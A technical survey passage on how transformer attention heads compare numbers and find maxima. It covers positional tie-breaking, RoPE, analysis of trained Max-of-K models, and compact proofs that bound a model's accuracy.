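Language models can compare numbers without being trained specifically to do so, and in the best-known account of how they do this, attention plays a modest part. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a small subset of the model's components, in which the last MLPs raise the probability of years after the start year. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), attention heads at the final position attend to the 32 regardless of its value and carry it to that position, where MLPs 8 to 11 do the comparison.

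The scores of these heads therefore identify where the start year is, and its size matters only afterwards. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the QK matrices of three of the heads into rank-one parts. In head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1), the strongest part favours the start-of-sequence token over everything after it, which is unrelated to ranking years. Newer models of about a billion parameters also do the task well. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE each gave a valid year as their top answer 99.6% of the time. The study shortlisted five heads per model by how strongly the final position attends to the start year, but this attention doesn't establish that a head causes the answer.

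A score based on size alone may not be precise enough in such models. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes, simple predictors trained on a model's internal vectors, to estimate the logarithm of each number. Comparing two estimates became unreliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. Probes trained to predict the result of the comparison directly generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. Those four models presumably compute the comparison internally in some more exact way. Some of the error may also come from the probes.

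In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found such a route in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads numbers digit by digit. They asked the model for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. One head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number's value, and copies the first number's size into the residual stream at the second. The two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so together they represent each pair of numbers as a point in a plane. Twelve MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 do most of the comparing, first within limited ranges of values and then over the whole range. The result is the position of the larger number. When the researchers transplanted activations from a run on (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model answered 3, the number in the first position, rather than 60.

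Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, give attention heads a larger role. They tested six models on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" In Qwen2.5-3B, transplanting the output of one head in layer 24 at the final position restored 37% of the difference between the yes and no logits. The two answers were clearly separated in that head's output but not in the input to its layer, so they conclude that the head helps create the signal. But they looked only at the two directions in which the input vectors vary most, and the signal could lie in other directions. The head could also have fetched the signal from the position of a number. That would fit the findings on Qwen2.5-7B, where the strongest head in Bhardia and colleagues' test is in layer 18, a few layers after the MLPs that Hindupur and colleagues identified. The prompts differ, so this is only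 a likely reading.

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal appeared before the layers containing the strongest heads, and no small group of heads stood out. All six models were most sensitive to the leading digit of each number.

Attention comes closer to choosing a maximum when Qwen2.5-7B compares three numbers. At the second and third numbers, the model computes a flag for whether that number is the largest so far. For [30, 90, 50], the flag is on at 90 and off at 50. At the last token before the answer, a head then attends to the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues don't know how the head finds it, but they suggest it attends to the last number whose flag is on, which is always the maximum. Such a head would only need to rank flags and positions, because the MLPs would already have compared the values. The causal evidence is weaker here than for pairs. Transplanting the flags shifted the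 output logits, but a stricter test, which counts changed answers, gave too little signal to use.

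## How queries and keys compare positions and break ties

Hindupur and colleagues suggest that a head in Qwen2.5-7B attends to the last number whose flag is on. Such a head has to score tokens by position as well as by content. It gets position information either from position vectors or from a rotation of the queries and keys. In both cases, the dot product that compares values can also compare positions.

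### Attending to a chosen position

Suppose one component of the position vector is the position number j. A constant query can then produce the score γj, which is highest at the last token, or −γj, which is highest at the first. In both cases the score drops by γ with each position away from the top token, so the bound for falling scores keeps the leak below e^(−γ) at any length.

If the query supplies a position t, the parabola that finds the closest number also finds the right position. The query γ(t, 1) and the key (2j, −j²) give the score γ(2tj − j²), which peaks at j = t. For the list [3, 9, 6, 1, 5] and t = 4:

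| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 8j − j² | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Weight at γ = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.570 | 0.210 |
| Weight at γ = 5 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

At γ = 1, a head that returns the number stored at position 4 outputs 2.97 instead of 1. A head that returns the position itself outputs 3.98, which is nearly right, because the errors from positions 3 and 5 cancel.

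Returning a position is useful for counting. Attention computes averages, so if a head attends equally to i tokens and c of them meet some condition, it can output only the fraction c/i. A second head can turn this fraction into the count c by looking up position c and returning its index.

The cancellation also explains the error bound of 1.5e^(−γ) that Yang and colleagues prove for this case in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*. Positions before t pull the average down and positions after t pull it up, so the error is at most the larger of the two pulls. A position k steps away has a weight of at most e^(−γk²) and moves the average by k times that weight. Each pull is therefore at most

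e^(−γ) + 2e^(−4γ) + 3e^(−9γ) + …

Comparison with an integral shows that the terms after the first add up to at most e^(−γ)/(2γ), which is no more than half of e^(−γ) when γ is at least 1. The error is largest when the target is at one end of the list, because there are no positions on the other side to offset it. With t = 5 and γ = 1, the head returns 4.71, an error of 0.29 against a bound of 0.55.

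In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues compare the parabola with three other ways to encode positions for lookup. The gaps here are differences between dot products:

| Encoding | Width for N positions | Gap at target t |
|---|---|---|
| One component per position | N | 1 |
| Random, nearly perpendicular vectors | grows with log N | at least ½, for a suitable width |
| j and j² | 2 | 1 |
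| Direction of the vector (j, 1) | 4 | about 2/t⁴ |

The last encoding uses layer normalisation to remove the vector's length. It works even if the head has only j/i and 1/i, because dividing both components by i leaves the direction unchanged. But the directions get closer together as the position increases, and at position 100 the gap is about 0.00000002. The parabola encoding avoids this, though one of its two components grows to N².

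A head at position i can find the previous token by looking up position i − 1. Another method uses two heads and needs only a positional encoding that alternates between −1 and 1. The first head attends to the latest visible even position, and the second attends to the latest visible odd one. At position 7 the first head finds position 6, and at position 8 the second finds position 7. An MLP then selects between the heads based on whether the current position is odd or even. If the mask also hides the current token, a single head that attends to the latest visible token is enough.

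### Breaking ties

Softmax would split its attention equally between the two 9s in [9, 3, 9, 5], but adding a small bonus that rises with position gives the later one more. If each token's score is its number plus a bonus of j/(2n), where j is its position and n = 4 is the length of the list, the scores become 9.125, 3.25, 9.375 and 5.5. The bonus is never more than ½, so it can't raise a smaller whole number above a larger one. The later 9 leads the earlier one by only 0.25, so it gets only 56% of the weight.

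Increasing the bonus alone can give a smaller item the highest score. With a bonus of j at position j, the scores in [9, 3, 8] become 10, 5 and 11, so the 8 wins. The head has to scale up the original scores along with the bonus. Multiplying both by 2γn, which is 24 for γ = 3, increases the later 9's lead to 6 and its weight to 99.8%.

Yang and colleagues give three versions of this construction for original scores s in which the winner leads every lower score by at least 1:

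| Token selected among ties | New score |
|---|---|
| Rightmost | 2γn(s + j/(2n)) |
| Leftmost | 2γn(s − j/(2n)) |
| Rightmost, with a bonus that doesn't depend on n | γn²(s − 1/j) |

In each case, a rival k positions from the selected token scores at least kγ less, so the error bound for falling scores applies.

The factor of n is unavoidable if any two neighbouring tokens might tie. To separate every such pair by γ, the position term must change by at least γ at each step, which adds up to at least γ(n − 1) over the whole list. Genuine differences in score must be larger than that, or position would override them. The −1/j bonus needs a factor of n² because its steps shrink along the list, and the last is only 1/(n(n − 1)), or about one millionth for 1,000 tokens.

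For 1,000 tokens and γ = 3, the position term alone spans 2,997, more than 90 times the widest score range that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma. If tied tokens are always far apart, the position term can rise more slowly and span a much smaller range.

### Growing encodings or rescaled scores

Some part of the model has to supply the factor of n. A theorem by Michael Hahn, which Yang and colleagues build on, covers softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded position vectors, and position-wise layers that amplify differences by at most a limited factor. In these models, changing one input token changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n.

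One solution is to let the position encoding grow with the list length n. If the position vector contains n, the query can use it to multiply every score by n. Another solution is to keep the encodings bounded and multiply the scores by n directly, as an inverse temperature that depends on length. Within a single tie-breaking head, the two methods produce the same scores.

Growing encodings and rescaled scores make different assumptions about the rest of the model. Growing encodings work with ordinary softmax, but the residual stream must carry numbers as large as n without losing precision. The constructions also omit layer normalisation, which would shrink large vectors. Rescaled scores avoid large entries in tie-breaking, but the attention code needs the length, and the same factor sharpens every head in the model. The counting lookup still needs encodings that grow as n² with rescaled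 scores, and as n³ with ordinary softmax.

A model that generates text one token at a time doesn't know the final length. It can use the −1/j bonus and multiply the scores at position i by i², through either the encoding or the temperature. It can compute 1/j itself with a head that attends equally to all visible tokens, if the first token carries a 1 and the others carry 0.

### Trained heads that select by position or content

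Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the list. Each pair rotates at a different rate, some quickly and others slowly.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues studied how heads use this encoding. They call a head positional if its scores stay at the same positions when tokens trade places, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. They measure this by swapping pairs of tokens and comparing the attention weights before and after. In 2025, their group used the same measure and found that heads in many real models tend to be positional in early layers and symbolic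 in deeper ones.

The new study used 12-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on two tasks. In the number task, the last token is the number of positions to go back. If the token there is also a number, the chain goes back that many more positions, and so on until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the next pair in the chain, which ends at a letter paired with a number. Each task had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, with chains of one to four hops.

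The letter model used only symbolic heads, while the number model used positional heads to follow the hops and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the later layers. In both models, accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number model learned one-hop chains first and longer ones later, as more positional heads formed, whereas the letter model learned all lengths almost together.

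Urrutia and colleagues also built a one-layer version of each kind of head by hand, using a single RoPE angle θ. In the positional head, all keys are the same vector. A query for the token m positions back starts out rotated by −mθ, so a token at distance x scores cos((x − m)θ). The score is highest at x = m, but tokens at other distances can score almost as high. At θ = 0.8, about the average angle in the second layer of the trained number model, the target's neighbours score 0.30 less than the target. A token eight positions from the target scores only 0.007 less, because eight rotations of 0.8 radians add up to close to a full circle. At 55 positions, the difference is 0.0002.

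A longer list contains more distances, so some token is likely to come even closer. The researchers bound the gap by 2π²/n², which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. In the symbolic head, by contrast, rotation only disturbs the match between letters, and a very small angle does little harm. With eight letters and the trained letter model's angle of 0.0027, the corresponding bound is 0.26 for 17 tokens and 0.13 for 100. At an angle of zero, the bound doesn't shrink as the list grows.

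These bounds hold for a head that uses one angle, but the trained models had 64 available. Hampe and colleagues placed 1,000 tokens on a circle for dictionary lookup and found a score gap of 0.000010 between an exact match and the closest other token. Adding a second angle, in the form of a circle on which the tokens advance 88 times as fast, raised the gap to 0.0077. The 1/n² limit therefore applies to the simplest positional head, and a trained head could do better.

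The trained models still differed in the predicted direction. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the lists by adding irrelevant tokens at the start, without changing the chains. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about fifty times its training length, while the number model barely generalised. The comparison may make the letter model look better than it is, because only 64 letter-number pairs exist and a list of 850 tokens must repeat many of them. If some repeats were copies of the answer, they would have helped, just as copies of a maximum do.

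The researchers then gave one-hop versions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. With 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. With 32 tokens, they scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. These results fit the theory, but the tests measured only the models' answers, and the models could have failed at counting for other reasons.

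### When position should and should not count

A head that finds the maximum should behave like the symbolic heads, because moving the 9 doesn't change the answer. Even a small dependence on position can cause errors in a long list. In the running example, where the score step is 0.5, a bonus of 0.01 per position gives an 8 the same score as a 9 that comes 50 positions earlier. RoPE can cause the same problem. If a head's score is the token's number times the cosine of the rotation, with the letter model's angle of 0.0027 per position, a 9 more than 176 positions back scores less than an 8 at the query's own position.

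A model can also find an extreme value without using attention scores to compare values. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) studied transformers whose attention weights depend only on position. To find a minimum, two heads fetch numbers from fixed positions, an MLP keeps the smaller one, and the next layer compares the numbers kept. To find a maximum, the MLP keeps the larger one instead. This method is exact but needs about log₂ n layers (ten for 1,000 numbers), whereas a single ordinary attention layer can find an approximate answer.

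Back de Luca and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and position-only models on numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on wider ranges. The position-only models were much more stable on all five numerical tasks, which included running minimum and sorting. List lengths were fixed, so these tests don't show how either model performs on longer lists. On a task that required following matches between tokens, ordinary transformers reached almost zero loss with three layers, and the position-only models generally did worse.

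Finding the most recent match requires both content and position. In the sequence A C A B D A, the task is to predict what follows the last A from what followed the previous one. The *Cookbook* construction first copies each token's predecessor into its position. A second layer then matches the positions whose predecessor is an A, which are the C in second place and the B in fourth. Without a position term, the head averages the two. If a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the first tie-breaking formula with γ = 3 gives 42 to the C, 48 to the B and at most 18 to any other token. The B then gets 99.8% of the weight.

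Dictionary lookup is easier in one respect, because each key occurs only once and the order of the entries doesn't matter. But if each value comes one position after its key, the model still has to combine the two before it can match by content. Hampe and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its size (heads times width times bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to N log N for N possible tokens. Two layers can do it with a size that grows only as log N. The one-layer models they trained reached at most 22% accuracy on dictionaries of 10 entries drawn from 20 tokens, and less than 1% on 100 entries drawn from 1,000. The models that did learn dictionary lookup were given each key and its value in the same position.

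## A trained head that finds the largest number

One layer with one head is enough to find the largest number in a list, as the Max-of-K models of Gross and colleagues show. Each token holds both the number to compare and the number to return, so the task avoids the step that one-layer models fail at in dictionary lookup. Training gave the Max-of-K models a head much like the hand-built one that ranks numbers with a constant query.

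### The models and their accuracy

The main experiment used lists of four numbers, each chosen independently and uniformly from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest list length for which they could run a model on every possible input. There are 64⁴ such lists, or about 16.8 million. The residual stream and the head both have width 32, and the model has learned position vectors but no biases or layer normalisation.

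The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, under 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists, and training took less than an hour on one CPU. Across all possible lists, accuracy averaged 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between models. An average model gets about 13,400 lists wrong. The standard deviation is nearly twice the average error rate, which suggests that a few models do much worse than the rest.

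Because the researchers knew the exact accuracy, they could also compare it with formal proofs about the same models. Later studies applied the approach to other tasks, such as group operations, but according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), researchers still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task.

### A score table with one large component

Gross and colleagues examined the QK circuit with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered from largest to smallest. Each rank-one table is the product of a singular value, a vector with one entry per query token and a vector with one entry per key token. Both vectors have length 1, so the singular value measures the size of the rank-one table.

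The hand-built head for the largest number has only one component, and the trained heads come close to that. Before division by √32, the first singular value of their tables averaged about 7,800 and the second about 13. After division, the root-mean-square entry is about 22 in the first component and 0.04 in the second.

The first component's query-side vector is nearly constant. Its entries are about 0.1243, while a constant unit vector with 64 entries would have 0.125 everywhere. The last token therefore has almost no influence on how the head ranks the list, though it has some on how sharply the head separates the numbers. If 0.1243 is the average entry, the entries must have a standard deviation of about 0.013, or 11% of the average, and the score steps vary by the same percentage. A heatmap of one model that the researchers studied closely shows this variation as light and dark bands,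 one for each query token.

The vector on the key side rises with every number. The score increases by an average of 1.236 from one number to the next, so each number gets about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much weight as the number just below it. From 0 to 63, the scores span about 78, more than twice the widest range found in the Gemma models.

With a step this large, attention is almost hard on most lists. The two largest of four random numbers are 12.8 apart on average, and at that distance the second-largest number gets about a ten-millionth of the maximum's weight. Leaked attention is a problem only when the largest numbers are close together.

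The first singular value also shows roughly where the scores are centred. With a constant query and scores that rise linearly in steps of 1.236, it would be about 16,300 if the scores started at zero and about 8,300 if they were centred on zero. The measured value of 7,800 is much closer to the second, so small numbers must have negative scores and large numbers positive ones. As in the hand-built head, centring the scores allows the same spread with shorter keys.

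### Where the constant query comes from

The last token can be any number, so the constant part of the query must come from something all queries share. A likely source is the position vector of the last place, which enters every query because the model always answers from that place. Gross and colleagues included this vector in the table they decomposed.

Earlier one-layer models with the same width and number range, trained on lists of two to six numbers, support this explanation. For lists of two, a plot of the QK circuit from the token embeddings alone showed no readable pattern. When the plot also included the position vectors, larger numbers consistently had higher scores. A head may therefore need position vectors even when the order of the list doesn't affect the answer. The ranking appeared only in the attention from the last position. Attention from earlier positions looked close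 to random, as expected when training never uses their outputs.

In the Max-of-4 models, the differences between positions have little effect. They change a score by 0.31 on average, about a quarter of a score step. When Gross and colleagues set these differences to zero, a test called zero ablation, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The head must therefore choose mainly by value, although a quarter of a step could still change the result for a few very close lists.

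### Copying through a narrow head

The OV circuit copies most numbers. On average, a diagonal entry exceeds the other entries in its row by 21.68, so attending to a 40 raises the logit of 40 well above that of a typical wrong answer. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all numbers above roughly 6 or 7, depending on the model. For smaller numbers, attending to one can raise another number's logit more.

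Training does little to correct errors in copying small numbers. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists have a maximum of 6 or less, so about 55 of them would appear among 384,000 random training lists. In all other lists, the head gives most of its attention to larger numbers, and the OV rows for small numbers hardly affect the answer. Failing on all 2,401 lists would account for less than a fifth of the average number of errors, so most of the errors must have another cause.

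The head's width also limits how evenly it can copy. Perfectly even copying would require a 64 by 64 table with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, which has rank at least 63. The head's OV circuit has rank at most 32, so some wrong answers must get more support than others. Gross and colleagues did not find out how the circuit fits the copying of 64 numbers into 32 dimensions, so they list it among the parts they do not understand mechanistically.

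A width of about 32 is nevertheless reasonable for this task. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) studied a single softmax head followed by a linear readout, which is the Max-of-K design without the direct path. They constructed a head that finds the minimum, and a small change makes it find the maximum. For M possible numbers, its value vectors need 8 ln M components, rounded up, and every component can be a whole number. For 64 numbers, that is 34 components, two more than the trained models have.

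The two remaining parts of the model have small effects. Position has a negligible effect on the OV circuit, and the entries of the direct path have an average size of 2.54. In the model studied closely, the direct path mainly favours larger answers, whatever the last token is. This is a sensible default because the maximum of four random numbers averages 50.7, while a single one averages 31.5. The direct path also slightly favours the last token as the answer.

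### When a leak changes the answer

The answer margin is the correct answer's output logit minus the highest wrong one, and the model is right when the margin is positive. To calculate it, write OV(x, y) for the entry in row x and column y of the OV circuit. If m is the maximum, t is a wrong answer and position effects are negligible, then

lead of m over t = Σⱼ aⱼ · [OV(xⱼ, m) − OV(xⱼ, t)] + direct(m) − direct(t)

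The answer margin is the smallest of these leads over all wrong answers.

Copies of the runner-up are again the most dangerous rivals. Suppose a list of K numbers has one m and K − 1 copies of t, with a score gap of g. Full attention to m would put m ahead of t by some amount D, and full attention to t would put t ahead of m by some amount P. Without the direct path, the softmax weights give

lead of m over t = (e^g · D − (K − 1) · P) / (e^g + K − 1)

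So m beats t only if e^g is greater than (K − 1) · P/D. With uniform copying, where every diagonal entry exceeds all others in its row by the same amount c, both D and P equal c, and the condition is the earlier one, that e^g exceeds the number of copies. If t is the number just below m, the gap is one score step s, and the condition becomes

**e^s > K − 1**

The average Max-of-4 model barely satisfies this condition, because e^1.236 is 3.44 and K − 1 is 3. Setting c to 21.68, the average lead of the diagonal, gives these margins:

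| List | Weight on 50 | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 10, 10 | 0.77 | 11.9 |
| 50, 49, 49, 10 | 0.63 | 5.7 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49, 49 | 0.46 | −1.6 |

With three 49s, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the answer is still right. A fourth 49 would make it wrong. The last row is hypothetical, since the model has position vectors for only four places.

These margins are calculations from averages that Gross and colleagues reported, not measurements on these lists. They assume uniform copying, which a head of width 32 cannot achieve, and they omit the direct path. The omitted effects are large enough to matter for the list with three 49s, which needs a step of at least ln 3, or 1.10. In the model studied closely, the score difference per unit of value averaged 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a step below 1.10 would not be unusual. A typical position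 effect of 0.31 is also larger than the 0.14 by which the average step exceeds the threshold. The direct path could also reverse the answer, since its average entry of 2.54 is larger than the margin of 1.5.

### Uneven copying and near-ties

Lists with one maximum and three copies of its lower neighbour cannot explain the errors of an average model, because only 252 of the 16.8 million lists have this form and the model makes about 13,400 errors. With the average step and uniform copying, the simplified model would make no errors on lists of four.

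Measurements from the model studied closely show how uneven copying could cause more errors. When its head attends only to the maximum, the correct output logit typically leads the highest wrong one by at least 7. This lead is much smaller than the average of 21.68 because it is measured against only the highest wrong logit in the row. The other numbers in the list can reduce it. The highest and lowest output logits within a single row of the OV circuit differ by about 43, so in the worst case a number with all the attention could favour some wrong answer by that much.

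The head reduces this push according to how far the number is below the maximum. With a score step of 1.22, the worst case is as follows, relative to the weight on the maximum:

| Distance below the maximum | Relative weight | Worst push from one number | Worst push from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 12.8 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

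If we leave out the direct path and position effects, a lead of 7 is enough for the model to output the maximum when three other numbers are each at least three below it. It is also enough when one other number is two below the maximum, but a single number one below could make the model answer wrongly. The wrong answer could even be a number that isn't in the list, because a 49, for example, could raise that number's output logit.

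In the worst case, a list contains both its maximum and the number just below it. These near-ties are the most likely source of errors, but they make up only about 6.1% of all four-number lists. Even if every error fell on a near-tie, the 151 models would still answer 98.7% of near-ties correctly on average.

### What accuracy on random lists can hide

Gross and colleagues also trained 604 models on longer lists, one set for each combination of length and number range. They estimated these models' accuracy from samples because there were too many lists to try them all. Under uniform copying, the K − 1 condition sets the smallest safe score step at ln(K − 1):

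| List length K | Possible numbers | Average accuracy | Step needed for K − 1 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 2.94 |

Accuracy stays high, but it can't show whether a model meets the condition. Of the about 10^36 possible lists of 20, only 1,260 have one maximum and 19 copies of the number just below it. A model could fail on all of them with no visible change in accuracy. Checking for these failures requires constructing such lists deliberately or calculating the margin from the weights.

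The condition also assumes that neighbouring numbers raise their own output logits equally. The safe step depends on P/D, so a smaller step can work if the output logits favour the larger of two neighbours. For five numbers and a step of 1.236, an advantage of 1.6 would be enough. The direct path favours larger numbers, but if that preference rises smoothly from 0 to 63, it gives 50 little advantage over 49.

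### Several heads in one layer

A model with more than one head doesn't have to rely on a single head to find the maximum. In the four-head model from Bau Lab's single-digit puzzle, the heads distribute their attention from the answer token very differently, as *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)* shows:

| Head | Most-attended number is the maximum | Weight on the maximum | Weight on special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
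| 0 | 51% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Head 3 resembles the single head of the Max-of-4 models. Head 2 also gives the maximum a lot of weight, while heads 0 and 1 attend mostly to special tokens.

One person's informal working notes from 2026 suggest that some of these heads can partly replace one another. Cutting head 2's attention from the answer token to the maximum lowered accuracy from 100% to 64%, and doing the same in head 3 lowered it to 70%. Cutting both lowered it to 44%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. To bring accuracy back to 100%, head 2 needed only about 8% of its original attention to the maximum and head 3 about 17%. Since the model only has to give the correct digit the highest output logit, it can tolerate much weaker attention than it normally uses.

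The notes estimate that head 3 supplies about 65% of the direct contribution to the output logits and head 1 about 0.8%. They also propose that heads 0 and 1 form one group, heads 2 and 3 form another, and the model needs at least one head from each. This is hard to reconcile with the attention figures. In a one-layer model, a head that attends only to special tokens adds the same vector for every list, so head 1 can add at most a fixed offset. It is unclear why the model would need such a small offset, or how it could replace head 0, which attends partly to the numbers. The notes are exploratory, and the grouping needs a more careful test.

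Another experiment in the notes used lists with one 2 and four 1s, which are the hardest kind under the K − 1 condition. Moving the 2 to each of the five places changed head 3's attention but not the combined output of the heads, as expected if the head follows the 2 and copies its value but not its position. With ten digits and five places, the puzzle has 100,000 possible lists, and 45 of them have one maximum and four copies of the next lower digit. That is about 30 times the share of the corresponding lists in Max-of-4, so training has more chances to correct errors on them.

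A second head helps more when one layer has to find both the largest and the smallest number. Attention scores that rise with the number suit finding the largest but give the smallest the least weight, so a linear readout can detect the smallest only if its value vector stands out clearly. Hsu and Xu proved that a single head can find both only if its value vectors are wide or precise enough. For n numbers from a range of M, the width of the value vectors multiplied by a measure of their precision and length must grow at least as fast as √M or n, whichever is smaller. With two heads, one can give larger numbers higher scores while the other gives smaller numbers higher scores, and the width needed grows only with the logarithm of M. For four numbers between 0 and 63, the single-head bound is too weak to rule out using one head.

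## Proving a head's accuracy by reducing lists to a few cases

Tests on random lists almost never include the hardest lists for a Max-of-K model, such as one 50 among copies of 49. Testing every list would include them, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues instead checked a small set of lists and used the results to prove that a model answers at least a certain share of all lists correctly.

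### The two parts of a proof

Each theorem gives a lower bound b on a model's accuracy over all possible lists, with every list counted equally. It applies to one trained model with known weights, so it doesn't establish what training usually produces.

The first part of the proof is a computation that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The same argument therefore covers all 151 models, and only the computation has to run again for each. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the team wrote the general arguments on paper, although a proof assistant, software that checks every step, could also handle them.

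Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations in its computation, because the written argument is tiny by comparison. They don't count the time spent studying the model or searching for the proof. They measure tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy, so a tightness of 1 means the two are equal.

A short proof is easy to find if the bound can be weak. Proving that a model's accuracy is at least 0 takes no computation. Running the model on half of all lists, chosen from those it answers correctly, proves a bound of 0.5 with half the computation of running it on all of them. A proof that uses knowledge of the model has to give a higher bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

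### The brute-force proof

The brute-force computation runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the share of correct answers. This share is the accuracy by definition, so the general argument is trivial and the result is exact, with a tightness of 1.

Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every list takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or about a minute of computing. Each extra item multiplies the number of lists by 64. For lists of 20 items, the estimate is 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took.

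### From mixed lists to pure ones

A shorter proof is possible because the tokens in a list affect the answer margin in a simple way. Leave position aside for now, and fix the maximum m, the last token q and one wrong answer t. Let s(x) be the score of token x when q makes the query, and define the contribution of x as

u(x) = e^s(x) · [OV(x, m) − OV(x, t) + direct(m) − direct(t)]

The direct path can go inside the brackets because the attention weights add up to 1. Multiplying the lead of m over t by the softmax denominator then leaves a plain sum:

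(lead of m over t) · Σⱼ e^s(xⱼ) = Σⱼ u(xⱼ)

The denominator is positive, so m scores higher than t exactly when the sum on the right is positive. With m, q and t fixed, each term of the sum depends only on its own token.

Now call a place free if it is not the last place and does not hold the maximum. Suppose there are f free places, holding x₁ to x_f, and let F be the total contribution of all the other places. The sum for this mixed list is

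F + u(x₁) + … + u(x_f)

If every free place held x₁ instead, the sum would be F + f·u(x₁), and likewise for the other tokens. The average of these f sums is exactly the sum for the mixed list. If all of them are positive, their average must be positive too. The same reasoning applies to every wrong answer, so **if the model is right whenever all the free places hold the same token, for each token in the mixed list, it is right on the mixed list.**

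The list [9, 7, 5, 3] shows this in the running example, where each score is half the number and full attention to a token adds 10 to that token's own output logit. The maximum is 9, the last token is 3, and the free places hold 7 and 5. There is no direct path. When 9 is compared with the wrong answer 7, the 9 contributes 10·e^4.5 ≈ 900, each 7 contributes −10·e^3.5 ≈ −331, and the 5 and the 3 contribute nothing.

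| List | Sum against answer 7 | Sum against answer 5 | Lead of 9 over 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7, 3 | 238 | 900 | 1.5 |
| 9, 5, 5, 3 | 900 | 657 | 7.6 |
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | 569 | 778 | 4.1 |

In both columns of sums, the last row is the average of the two rows above it. The three lists have different denominators, so the last row's lead isn't a plain average of the other two, but it always lies between them. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. Their own proof replaces one token at a time and shows that the lead on a mixed list always lies between the leads on two purer lists.

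The reverse does not hold. The model is right on [9, 8, 5, 3], where the sum against the wrong answer 8 is 900 − 546 = 354, but wrong on [9, 8, 8, 3], where that sum is 900 − 1,092 = −192. A proof based only on lists with a repeated token therefore cannot count [9, 8, 5, 3] as correct.

### Counting lists without running them

Gross and colleagues call a list a pure sequence if it has at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other token smaller than the maximum. The proof has to examine only these lists, which include the hardest kind, a maximum with K − 1 copies of its lower neighbour.

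For each combination of maximum, last token and number of free places f, the computation fills all the free places with one smaller token at a time and records which tokens pass. If p tokens pass, the model is right on every list whose free places hold only those tokens. The computation counts these lists by multiplying p^f, the number of ways to fill the free places, by the number of ways to choose which places are free.

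Suppose the maximum is 50, there are two free places, and every smaller number passes except 49. The proof then covers 49² = 2,401 of the 2,500 ways to fill those places. It does not cover any filling that contains a 49, including many that the model answers correctly.

Lists of four have about 179,000 combinations of maximum, last token, repeated token and number of free places, which is about 94 times fewer than the number of lists. The computation also saves work on each case by calculating the QK and OV circuits and the direct path once, then looking up their entries.

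### The worst order of the tokens

The trained models have position vectors, so the order of a list can affect the answer slightly. Checking every order of the first K − 1 tokens would take little compute for four tokens but a lot for 20. The proof instead finds the worst order, treating the effect of position on the scores separately from its effect on the output logits.

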